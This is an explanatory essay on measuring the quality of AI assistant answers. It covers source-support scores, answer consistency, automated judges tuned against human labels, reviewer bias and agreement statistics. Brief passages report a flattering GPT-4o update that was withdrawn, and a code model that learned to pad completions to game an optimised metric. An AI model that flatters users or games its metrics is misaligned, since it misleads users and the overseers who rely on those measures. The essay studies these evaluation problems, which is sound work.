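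Now suppose the airline used to refund basic tickets up to a day before departure, and its search function still returns the old page. When a customer asks about cancelling a basic ticket, the assistant replies that the ticket is refundable, the deadline is a day before departure, the refund covers the whole fare, and the money goes back to the card. The old page supports all four claims, so the score is 4 ÷ 4 = 1.0. But the answer is false, and a customer who relies on it loses the fare.

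Better software for splitting and matching claims wouldn't help, because the score already measures agreement with the documents correctly. Friel and Sanyal use one prompt to look for claims that stray from the documents and another to look for false claims about the world. The second prompt is unlikely to catch this error either, because a judge model would need someone to supply the refund policy that applies this month.

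In *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses*, Jumani and Meyerzon (2026) describe a version of this problem at Dropbox, giving a judge that scores outdated information too highly as an example of a failure their method can correct. Human reviewers mark such answers with a code for stale evidence and explain their scores, and an optimisation program revises the judge's instructions until the judge's scores agree better with the reviewers'. The airline can fix its refund page problem more simply, by giving every policy page an expiry date and having a rule reject answers that rely on an expired one.

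The formula also gives every claim equal weight. If the assistant adds four correct sentences from the policy page to its first answer, the score rises from 0.75 to 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875, but the customer still expects the money within three days. Leaving out an exception does not lower the score, so an operator needs a separate measure of completeness, as Dropbox has.

### Agreement among repeated answers

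A model that is guessing often gives a different answer when asked the same question again. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* in 2024, uses this inconsistency to find claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. In its example, a model names the correct target of the drug sotorasib on some attempts and a similar but incorrect one on others.

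The software collects several answers to one question and groups those with the same meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. In its simplest form, the score is the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If eight of ten replies promise a full refund and two promise a voucher, H = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2), or about 0.72. If all ten agree, H is 0. The score measures how consistent the model's answers are, which is useful only to the extent that consistent answers tend to be right.

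Entropy can miss a wrong answer that a model gives consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collected wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 extra attempts. It measured how often entropy ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Across four models and two sets of questions, the result was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between attempts, but 0.36 to 0.54 for repeated errors. That failure is almost true by definition, because the paper selected errors on which the answers agreed. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. The models are now old, so this may not hold for current ones.

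Different models seldom make the same mistake. When one model in the study consistently gave a wrong answer, a larger one from another company consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. That's a good reason to use a second model, but it wouldn't help with the outdated refund page, since both would read it and agree.

Repeating a request also requires care when an assistant can take actions. Repetition is harmless if the assistant only says whether a refund is due, but an assistant that can issue refunds might issue the same one ten times. OpenAI avoids this problem in its replays of coding agents by having another model imitate the tools' responses.

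### Automated judges with written criteria

A judge can assess qualities that are hard to put into a rule. Dropbox's judges receive the question, the answer, any source text and occasionally a reference answer, and return scores with a written explanation. In one sample output, an answer gets 4 for factual accuracy and 5 for clarity, but 1 for citations because it refers to a source that was not in the retrieved text. Jumani and Meyerzon describe later judges that examine the whole process, including what the assistant searched for and whether it chose the right context.

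Such a score measures how well an answer meets the written criteria as the judge model applies them. Even if the model applies them well, the criteria can be wrong. *RAGAL* (2026), on a technical-support assistant at a government agency, describes a judge that compared the assistant's answers with what human staff had done. The judge penalised the assistant because it could only suggest fixes, whereas the staff had fixed the problems. This produced a hallucination rate of 60%, which was almost entirely an artefact. The developers found this out when people checked 20 of the verdicts.

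The criteria can also lack a category for the fault. The judge for the coffee-ordering assistant could score the assistant only on whether it understood the customer, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies. Many faults concerned the contents of the cart or the order confirmation. Zhang and colleagues found 114 notes in which the judge described such a fault, and in 113 of them it marked the assistant down for brand tone. A manager who saw those scores would have tried to make the assistant friendlier instead of fixing how it handled orders.

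### What users do

Customers also provide evidence through their ratings and behavior, though the behavior can be ambiguous. A customer who rephrases a question may not have got an answer the first time, or may have just remembered a detail. One who leaves the conversation may have given up or may have everything they need.

Clicks have similar problems. In *Using LLMs to amplify human labeling and improve Dash search relevance*, Meyerzon (2026) describes them as incomplete and influenced by the existing order of the results, so Dropbox uses them to supplement human labels. They are most useful when they contradict the judge. If employees keep opening a document that the judge rated irrelevant, a person reviews the case. Dropbox allows people to do this review only on internal data, but a model can analyse customers' content within set limits, which is a reason besides cost to use automated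 scoring.

GitHub's assistant, Copilot, suggests code and reviews proposed changes to software. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes two live signals for its review comments: whether developers give them a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and whether they resolve the issue before accepting the change. GitHub adopted a stronger model, even though it made reviews 16% slower, because the rate of positive feedback rose by 6%.

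A resolved comment is still ambiguous, because developers can resolve one without agreeing with it. Since August 2026, GitHub (2026) has let them choose "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". A related product warns developers about passwords and keys left in their code. GitHub cautions that developers may dismiss a warning because it was a false alarm, but also because they replaced the key, accepted the risk or wanted to get on with the work.

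### When every metric passes the same wrong answer

All these metrics are proxies for whether the answer was right. Supporters suggest combining several, so that one catches what another misses. This often works. For instance, a rule would catch the missing citations that ROUGE missed. It fails when all the metrics miss the same error, as they do with the outdated refund page. The link opens, the page supports every claim, repeated answers agree, a judge that reads the same page approves, and the customer gives a thumbs-up.

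The airline can catch this error without a reference answer. When the customer cancels, the booking system will deny the refund, and software can match the denial to the assistant's earlier promise. The best live metrics may be ones like this, which are based on the consequences of an answer. But they are slower than a judge, and many answers have no consequences that the operator can see.

User ratings are biased because people tend to like answers that please them. A customer wrongly told that a ticket is refundable is happier than one correctly told that it isn't. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. Supporters of automated metrics can reply that operators should measure what users do afterward instead. GitHub's code-completion team tracked both how often developers accepted suggestions and how many characters of each suggestion stayed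 in their code.

Another reason for the change, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, was that a heavy focus on the acceptance rate could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but not worth much. Training created the opposite problem when an early version learned to write longer completions padded with comments, so the engineers added a penalty for unnecessary comments. Optimizing a metric weakens it as a measure of quality, even when the team is honest.

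Even a real improvement in a rate can be hard to interpret. GitHub has a feature that suggests a developer's next edit. For each release, it reports the change in the share of occasions when a suggestion appeared and the change in the acceptance rate. If the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that developers accept, multiplying the two changes gives the change in accepted suggestions.

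| 2025 release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +29.7% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

The acceptance rate rose most in November, when developers accepted slightly fewer suggestions. This could still be a real improvement. Developers had complained about too many suggestions, and they hid 25.6% fewer of them after the November release. But the acceptance rate alone would look the same if the model had stopped attempting anything difficult.

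Dropbox's main success came when Jumani and Meyerzon used their judges to choose new instructions for Dash. They report 26% fewer incomplete answers after launch, with improvements visible within 24 hours, but don't say who or what counted the incomplete answers. If the same judges did, some of the gain may come from answers that score better without being more useful. The usual protection is to keep at least one measure out of the optimisation and see whether it improves too.

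The remaining objection is that live metrics expose some users to bad answers. Operators can limit the harm by giving a new version to a small share of users first, as GitHub does with its edit suggestions, but a fixed test can catch some failures before that. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes such a case. Engineers replaced the tools Copilot uses to search code, expecting an improvement, but their internal benchmark showed that reviews cost more and found fewer problems. The records of each test run showed the assistant browsing widely instead of starting from the proposed change. The engineers rewrote its instructions before testing it on live reviews. There, the average cost was about 20% lower than in a control group, and they saw no loss of quality serious enough to stop the release.

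## The case for automated scoring kept in line by regular human review

Supporters of the third position argue that the airline's experts need to label only a small, well-chosen sample of conversations each week, with a written reason for each failure. An automated judge can score the rest of the 20,000 daily conversations. When the judge's verdicts or reasons differ too much from the experts', the operator corrects the judge.

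This approach could make up for the main weakness of each method. The weekly sample comes from recent answers, so it includes questions that nobody thought of when writing the fixed benchmark. The experts also know which refund policy applies this month, so they can fail an answer that an outdated page supports. An operator can use the experts' labels to correct the judge's average score statistically, or store some of the labeled answers as an *anchor set*, which the judge re-scores regularly to show whether its scoring has changed. But this assumes that the experts form their own opinions instead of approving the judge's, and know what standard they are applying.

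### How Netflix built its judge

In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a system of this kind that they built at Netflix. The paper covers it from the first human labels to weekly checks during a large experiment.

The system judges short messages, not open conversation. When Netflix recommends a title, it can add a sentence linking that title to something the member has watched, such as by calling a film a heartfelt holiday romance much like *My Secret Santa*. During the experiments, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of these explanations a week. The judge needs only the sentence and some data about the two or three titles involved. A refund conversation is harder to judge because the right answer can depend on the booking, several policy pages and what the customer said earlier.

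Netflix's writing experts first set the criteria and wrote guidelines with examples of borderline cases. They keep the criteria confidential, but three are mandatory, and each of those has its own judge. Human raters follow the guidelines, which also served as the first version of each judge's *rubric*, its written grading instructions.

The team then built a benchmark of about 900 explanations that people had labelled as passing or failing, with a written reason for every failure. Experts wrote some to illustrate known faults, a language model produced borderline cases, and the rest came from the system that writes Netflix's explanations. About 54% of the items are failures. Failures are much rarer in the system's ordinary output, but a benchmark that reflected this would contain too few to teach the judge anything. The judge's results on the benchmark therefore measure how well it agrees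 with people on difficult cases, not how many bad explanations members see.

### Tuning the judge on its reasons

The judge returns a verdict and a reason for each explanation. When the judge and the human rater both fail an explanation, a second model checks whether their reasons match. A third model then rewrites the rubric to correct wrong verdicts and right verdicts with the wrong reason. This repeats several times, and the team keeps the rubric that does best on a separate set of examples.

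Netflix needs the judge's reasons to be correct. If the judge rejects an explanation, the model that wrote it receives the reason and tries again, up to three times. A wrong reason would lead the model to change something that was fine and leave the fault in place. If the explanation still fails after the last attempt, Netflix drops it and the member sees none.

Kong and colleagues measure the quality of the judge's reasons with this formula:

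reasoning agreement = explanations that the judge and the human rater both fail for the same reason ÷ all explanations that the human rater fails

If people fail 100 explanations, and the judge fails 90 of these but gives a matching reason for only 72, its reasoning agreement is 72 ÷ 100 = 0.72. Comparing verdicts alone would count 90 successes, including 18 that the judge failed for the wrong reason. If the formula instead divided by the number of explanations that both failed, a judge could score 100% by failing only the ten most obvious cases and giving matching reasons.

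The formula does not include raters' reasons for passing an explanation, and Netflix's raters don't write any. An airline that copied the method would therefore need a separate criterion for whether the stated rule applies to the customer. Otherwise its experts might pass the refund answer because the customer was owed the money, and the judge would receive no information about the misapplied rule.

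The team chooses between rubrics by adding up three measures: the share of bad explanations that the judge rejects, the share of good ones that it passes, and reasoning agreement. The first counts three times as much as each of the others, because members see a bad explanation if the judge passes it, while a good one that it rejects is only revised or dropped.

Kong and colleagues compared this method with an otherwise identical one that corrected only wrong verdicts. They tested both on examples held back from tuning.

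| Criterion | Tuning on verdicts only | Tuning on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| First | Smaller gain in catching bad explanations | Larger gain, but the judge rejected more good explanations |
| Second | Little change, since the original rubric was already close to the maximum | No clear difference from tuning on verdicts only |
| Third | Every revision made the judge worse, so the team's rule kept what was essentially the original rubric | The judge caught more bad explanations, gave better reasons and passed slightly more good explanations |

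This is good evidence that written reasons can improve a judge's verdicts as well as its explanations, at least where the original rubric has room for improvement. Human labels determined whether the judge had caught a bad explanation, so this gain doesn't depend on the model that compares reasons. But the researchers ran each method eight times by reshuffling the same small benchmark, which is much weaker evidence than eight separate sets of examples would be.

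The gain in reasoning agreement is less certain because the model that measured it also guided the tuning. To check that model, trained raters compared 300 pairs of reasons, and its verdicts agreed with theirs 98.6% of the time. But if nearly all the pairs matched, a model that always answered "same reason" would also have done well. Comparing two reasons is also much easier than judging an explanation, as Kong and colleagues point out, so the figure does not measure the main judge's accuracy.

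### The weekly sample and the alert

Netflix draws about 300 explanations a week for people to read, including some that passed at the first attempt, some that passed after revision, and some that never passed. Raters need this last group to find good explanations that the judge wrongly rejected. The sample also favors newly added titles, where the material is most likely to be unfamiliar to the judge. An airline could similarly favor questions about new fares.

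At least three raters read each explanation, and the majority verdict counts as correct. The team scores the judge and every individual rater against this majority. It raises an alert if, on any of the three measures, the judge falls below this limit:

lowest acceptable score = average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

The standard deviation measures how far the raters' scores are spread around their average. If three raters catch 96%, 90% and 84% of the bad explanations, their average is 90% and the standard deviation is six percentage points. The judge then has to catch at least 78% (90 − 2 × 6).

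Kong and colleagues chose a moving limit so that a difficult week would not count against the judge. If harder cases make people disagree more, the limit drops. The team applies the rule to the whole sample and again to new titles alone, so that good results on familiar titles can't hide a problem with new ones.

The rule is fairly lenient, though. In the example, a judge that caught 79% of the bad explanations would be worse than all three raters and still pass. If the raters caught 95%, 80% and 65%, the limit would fall to 50%, and a judge that missed half the bad explanations would pass. Hard cases could produce such a spread, but so could unclear guidelines or a careless rater. However, each rater helps decide the majority verdict, which raises the raters' scores and makes the limit a little stricter. An airline that adopted the rule should probably add a fixed minimum, since a missed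 bad explanation costs customers as much money in a difficult week as in any other.

An alert is meant to start another round of tuning on a benchmark that includes the new labels. A person has to approve the revised rubric before the judge uses it, and the team keeps the old version in case the new one turns out worse.

The raters also found problems that the agreement scores did not show. Some explanations were acceptable or not depending on how confidently they were phrased. Some compared two stand-up comedy specials that shared the same descriptive tags but came from very different cultural settings. Others met every mandatory criterion but were still confusing or odd. A judge and a rater who follow the same guidelines can agree perfectly about such an explanation, because the guidelines don't cover its flaw. When a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines and re-tune the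 judge to match. I think this is the best argument for having people read answers every week, even when the agreement scores look fine.

### What the user experiment tested

Netflix tested the explanations for five weeks on tens of millions of members who used its mobile app. Compared with members who saw no explanations, those who saw them watched 0.2% more unfamiliar titles, and 0.3% more of their sessions ended in finding something to play. The 0.2% is a relative increase, so if unfamiliar titles had made up 20% of viewing before, their share would rise to 20.04%. Both differences were statistically significant, and Netflix considers changes of this size worthwhile at its scale. It received no user complaints about the quality of the explanations.

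But we can learn little about the judge from the experiment, because the other group saw no explanations at all. The gains might have been the same with an untuned judge, or with none. To find out what the human labels contributed, Netflix would have to compare explanations screened by the tuned judge with explanations screened by an untuned one.

The whole pipeline of writing, judging and revising cost a few thousand US dollars a week in model use, not counting the people's time. Having at least three raters read each of 300 explanations means at least 900 readings a week, or at least 30 hours of work at two minutes each. Policy experts reading refund conversations would need longer.

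More than three-quarters of the explanations passed within the three retries. In a separate test on 1,000 explanations, further retries raised the pass rate only slightly, and the weakest of four models was still below 50% after 12 retries. The same judge gave the advice and decided whether the new version passed, so, as at Dropbox, some of the increase in scores may not reflect better quality. An airline also can't drop an answer as easily as Netflix drops an explanation, although its assistant could pass the customer to a human agent.

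The judge stayed above the limit in every weekly sample, so the alert never triggered re-tuning in live use. The judge may have remained reliable, or the limit may have been too low to reveal a decline. The experiments lasted months, so they give no evidence about larger changes over several years. Netflix could test the alert by secretly substituting a worse judge for a week.

The judge and the model that checks its reasons come from the same base model family, so they may share blind spots. If neither recognised a cultural difference between two comedians, the checker might accept a vague reason from the judge as equivalent to a rater's precise one. The human check on 300 pairs makes this less of a worry but can't rule it out, especially for kinds of explanation that were rare in the sample.

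### Criteria that change during grading

Netflix's experts revised their guidelines because of what they learned from reading explanations. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) had already observed the same thing in people setting up automated checks for the first time. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, they asked nine professionals who worked with language models to try a tool called EvalGen. Most used it on a model that picked out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. The tool suggested criteria, the participants marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool chose the automated checks that best matched their marks.

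Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output with an entry that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Another was unsure whether "Nike" should count if the tweet contained only "#Nike", and said "it's hard to know until you see it". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also work out their criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues named *criteria drift*.

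This counts against a benchmark with every criterion fixed in advance, but it also makes human review less stable than it looks. Adding a criterion after finding a real fault is an improvement, but relaxing one because the model keeps breaking it may not be. If the airline's reviewers read 50 answers in a row that leave out the payment deadline, they may stop treating the omission as a fault, and a judge tuned on their labels would do the same.

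One participant had the opposite problem and twice gave a bad mark to outputs that seemed fine, to be consistent with earlier marks. Written reasons help because a reviewer can see which old labels depended on the changed criterion and revisit only those. An operator that changes its guidelines without doing this will tune its judge on two different standards.

The study was small, and each session lasted at most 75 minutes. The participants were also grading someone else's task without guidelines, so they probably changed their minds more than Netflix's trained raters do. The models have improved a great deal since 2024, but the finding is about people, and there is no obvious reason it would no longer hold.

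### Reviewers who approve the machine's verdict

Many operators try to save reviewers time by showing them the judge's verdict and asking them to correct it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested a similar arrangement with 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, the workers assigned topics to 200 excerpts from New York community conversations about health and vaccination. Some worked unaided, and others saw topics that OpenAI's GPT-4 had suggested. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a topic counted if at least three of them chose it.

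The workers' topics overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when the workers labelled unaided and by 81–87% when they saw its suggestions. With the suggestions, the number of excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" rose from four to 19. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when the researchers treated the unaided labels as correct and 0.79 when they treated the assisted labels as correct. GPT-4's own labels were the same both times.

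Some of the suggestions may have been good. The task was subjective, and unaided workers agreed only weakly to moderately with one another, so their labels weren't a very firm standard. Experts might also resist suggestions better than crowd workers do. But an operator that used assisted labels to measure its judge still could not tell how much of the agreement came from the judge's influence on the labels.

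Such influence would also defeat an alert like Netflix's. If the raters saw the judge's verdict first, their majority verdict would move towards the judge's, and the judge's score would rise even if its work hadn't improved. Kong and colleagues don't publish the details of how Netflix trains and calibrates its raters, so outsiders can't rule this out.

The obvious remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's assessment. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had people in Spain read witness statements and assess whether defendants were guilty. In the first experiment, with 150 participants, a fictitious AI system assessed two cases correctly and a third wrongly. Across the two experiments, wrong assessments reduced accuracy most when people saw them before making their own judgment. A warning may also help. *Warning people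 about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning made people take on less of an AI's bias, though the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task.

Hiding the verdict may not slow reviewers down much. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, unaided workers spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt, and those who saw GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 to 79. The assisted workers also had to rate the suggestions, which probably explains part of the difference, but there was no sign of the expected time saving.

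In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Laura Dietz agrees that grading first is safer but objects that it leaves people without support. Reviewers who have to turn a long answer and a complex rubric into a single score will interpret the rubric differently and overlook things. She would have experts list the information a good answer needs and a model check each answer for it. This makes good use of the experts' knowledge, but it brings back much of the work of writing a fixed benchmark, since someone has to make a list for every kind of question.

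### Expert review without an automated judge

An operator can also leave out the judge and have experts read every answer in a large sample. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised such a review with the BBC. BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to each assistant in 14 languages. The questions came from audience searches, but the assistants were answering test prompts rather than real users.

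271 journalists reviewed 2,709 answers to these questions and 353 answers to additional local ones, without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions to a broadcaster's reporting. They also described each significant problem. Staff at each broadcaster then checked that the evidence supported these findings. This check removes unfounded complaints but is less likely to find faults that the first journalist missed.

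The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems, at 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, and the other assistants in 30–37%.

A knowledgeable reviewer can catch errors that an automated check might miss. Asked in French whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini repeated jokes from a satirical Radio France programme as serious evidence. The reviewer, who was from Radio France, knew they were satire. Gemini also linked to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of the information in the answer. An automated check of source support would probably have caught the bad link, but if Gemini had linked to the radio programme instead, much of the answer would have passed, because the programme did contain the jokes.

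The reviewers were not neutral, since they work for organisations that want more control over how assistants use their journalism. They also asked each assistant to use their own organisation's reporting where possible, which ordinary users seldom do. This may have affected the sourcing results in particular. Still, the written descriptions let outsiders judge many of the complaints for themselves. The BBC/EBU toolkit also turned the findings into a list of error types, such as incorrect attribution of syndicated articles and an overconfident tone, which an operator could use in a judge's rubric.

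A review this large is slow. The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025 and published the results in October, by which time ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The results are also hard to compare over time. In the BBC's own data, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%, but some of that improvement may come from easier questions. The organisers had to choose the second set further in advance, so it probably contained fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants find hard.

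The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It does not seem to have published a repeat of the study by the following summer. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a July report on the union's call for AI companies to be more accountable, still used the October 2025 figures.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has since reviewed chatbots more frequently, but on fewer questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff annotated repeated answers to 22 of those questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, much as the airline's assistant applied the flexible-ticket rule to a basic ticket. They also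 sometimes presented outdated information as current.

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, used automated judges to cover more answers. According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, former officials, economists, journalists and other experts defined what a good answer to a news question looks like. The company adjusted its judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time, then had them grade 12,542 answers from four chatbots, about four times as many as the 271 journalists read. The company calls the answers "expert-judged", which overstates the experts' role, since models did the judging.

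The judges found factual errors in about 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. They agreed with the experts only 86% of the time, so these figures could be well off. If the two groups disagreed about accuracy in 14% of cases for every chatbot, the experts' figure could be from 5% to 23% for ChatGPT, 11% to 39% for Gemini and 27% to 55% for Claude. ChatGPT would still have a lower error rate than Claude, but Gemini could match either. The experts could narrow these ranges by reading a random sample of each chatbot's answers without seeing the judges' verdicts.

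## Can an automated judge recognise a wrong answer without a reference?

Forum AI's automated judges agreed with experts 86% of the time, but they could have caught most of the wrong answers or very few. When most answers are good, a judge can reach high agreement just by approving them.

Suppose the airline's experts label 1,000 answers and find 950 right and 50 wrong. Judge A passes all 1,000, so it agrees with the experts 95% of the time but catches none of the wrong answers. Judge B catches 40 of the 50 wrong answers but also fails 60 of the right ones. It is more useful than Judge A, even though it agrees with the experts only 93% of the time.

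Cohen's kappa (κ) shows the difference because it corrects for chance agreement, which depends on how often each grader passes answers. Judge A passes everything and the experts pass 95%, so chance agreement is 1.00 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95. Judge B passes 90% of answers, so chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86, and its κ is (0.93 − 0.86) ÷ (1 − 0.86) = 0.50.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
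|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Right answers passed | 950 of 950 | 890 of 950 |
| Agreement with experts | 95% | 93% |
| Chance agreement | 95% | 86% |
| κ | 0 | 0.50 |

By a common convention, a κ of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". But κ also depends on how common failures are, so values from different datasets are hard to compare. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), people read messages that AI agents had drafted. Pairs of annotators agreed 78.4% of the time on whether a message leaked private information and 75.8% of the time on whether it left out something relevant. Yet κ was 0.56 for leaks and only 0.12 for omissions, largely because annotators saw omissions in 16.5% of messages.

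Two rates are a safer guide: the share of wrong answers the judge catches and the share of right answers it passes. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which compares a judge's verdicts on legal answers with human ones, these rates were about 97% and 85%. At the airline, a judge with those rates would catch 48 of the 50 wrong answers but also fail about 140 right ones, so three-quarters of the answers it failed would be right.

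Correlation, another popular measure, has a different flaw, because a judge that marks every answer too harshly can still rank the answers almost perfectly. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models as judges on 1,994 answers that experts had scored. The scores of 36 models correlated with the experts' at 0.80 or higher, but only 27 of those models also came close to the κ of 0.80 that the experts reached with one another. All the judges were given the correct answers.

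### What a reference adds

Comparing an answer with a stored correct one is fairly easy for a model. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge given the correct answers agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of short factual questions with one answer and 99.3% of those with several.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the judge has no reference answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, such as how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts, and a full reference answer to each. Each question took about an hour to write and check. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark and had six models answer all 200.

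Three annotators labelled each of the 1,200 responses. They failed any response with a wrong intermediate step, so they would have failed the refund answer that cites the flexible-ticket rule. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict. In Kensho's published *No Free Labels* dataset, one annotator marked an answer about pension plans "correct" and two marked it "not sure". Customers ask unclear questions too, so the judges would probably do somewhat worse in practice.

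Five of the six models then acted as judges. Because these models had also answered the questions, the researchers could compare how well each judge graded responses to questions it had got right and questions it had got wrong. The table gives each judge's agreement (κ) with the experts.

| Judge | No reference, question it could answer | No reference, question it could not answer | Human reference, question it could answer | Human reference, question it could not answer |
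|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, most of the judges were little better than chance on questions they could not answer. A reference raised GPT-4o's κ on those questions from 0.16 to 0.81. It graded the same responses both times, so an unusual mix of right and wrong responses can't explain the rise. Yi is a partial exception, since its two results without a reference are within the margin of error of each other. Across all the questions, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, reached a κ of 0.63 with a human reference, while the much stronger GPT-4o reached 0.47 without one.

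Asking the judge to write its own reference first doesn't solve the problem. When GPT-4o had to choose the better of two responses to a question it could not answer, its κ was 0.30 with no reference and 0.16 with its own. The correctness of the reference matters most. References that GPT-4o wrote and people checked worked nearly as well as human ones (0.61 against 0.69). When the researchers edited human references to make the final answer wrong, κ fell to 0.21, well below the 0.46 for no reference. An airline that changes its refund policy but forgets to update its stored answers would give its judge similarly wrong references.

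The study's design probably exaggerates the benefit of a reference somewhat. The annotators followed instructions to grade as if the reference were correct, so a judge with the same reference was doing almost the same task. The judge models are also old, and current models could answer many more of the questions.

Better models don't remove the problem, though. If the airline uses the same model as assistant and judge, most of the assistant's wrong answers will be to questions the judge can't answer either. As the model improves, there are fewer of these questions and the judge agrees with people more often on average, but the wrong answers that remain are the ones the judge is worst at recognising.

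### How current judges compare with people

In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) evaluated an assistant that tells university students how to postpone an exam, a task close to the airline's work. Three people scored its answers to 43 questions for source support and correctness, each from 0 to 2. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored the same answers, guided by the retrieved policy text and three sample gradings.

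For source support, κ between the judge and the people was only 0.40 on individual answers, even though their average scores were almost identical (1.67 and 1.63). A dashboard showing only the averages would make the agreement look excellent. For correctness, κ was 0.14, and the judge gave higher scores on average than the people did (1.44 against 1.24).

To save money, the assistant ran on a small model in compressed form. When the developers tried the uncompressed version on another company's servers, κ for correctness rose to 0.46. The answers also improved much more in the people's assessments than in the judge's. A university that relied on the judge would therefore have underestimated how much quality it was losing by using the compressed model. With only 43 questions, the exact figures are uncertain. The people also disagreed among themselves, with an average κ of 0.60 on correctness.

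*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) got much better results with a newer judge and narrower questions. The benchmark has 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a dinner party from files that contradict one another. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, judges 90 of them. It opens the files the assistant created or changed and decides one yes-or-no criterion at a time, without seeing the reference answer.

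Human graders decided 290 of the same criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts, and 278 of these had a clear result. The judge's verdicts matched the human results 89.9% of the time, with a κ of 0.75. The graders confirmed 186 of the judge's 198 passes (94%) but only 64 of its 80 fails (80%). On safety criteria, such as not revealing a private calendar entry, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes and 10 of 17 fails.

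In this sample, the judge caught 10 of the 13 safety failures that people identified. That overstates how many it would catch in ordinary use, because the researchers sampled passes and fails separately, and fails are more common in the sample than in the full benchmark. There, 94% of safety criteria pass. Adjusting for this gives:

failures caught = 0.06 × 10 ÷ 17 = 3.5% of all safety verdicts

failures missed = 0.94 × 3 ÷ 84 = 3.4% of all safety verdicts

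On this estimate, the judge misses about half of the safety failures, even though nearly all its passes are correct. The estimate depends on just three missed failures, so the real share could be quite different. But an operator whose assistant is usually right should expect the same effect and have people check a good number of the answers the judge passes, as well as those it flags.

Mistakes on single criteria also add up, because a *ShellBench* task passes only if every criterion passes. Half the tasks have eight or more criteria. If a judge is right on 95% of criteria and its mistakes are independent, it will get all eight right only 66% of the time (0.95⁸). Koc and colleagues did not collect human verdicts on whole tasks, but when the judge repeatedly graded 40 unchanged submissions, six received both a pass and a fail.

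This judge also relied on human knowledge, because people wrote and reviewed the criteria for each task in advance. The criteria therefore contain part of what a reference answer would. Nobody can write such criteria for a live question before a customer asks it.

### Giving the judge human notes

Notes that people wrote about one answer can help an automated judge grade another answer to the same question. Tamber and colleagues tested this with four judges from Google and OpenAI on 60 messages that the researchers had carefully labelled. Crowd workers had also labelled the messages and explained their choices. The table shows the judges' average agreement (κ) with the researchers' labels.

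| What the judge saw | Leaks | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| No human notes | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Notes on another message for the same task | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Notes on both messages, including the one it was grading | 0.59 | 0.47 |

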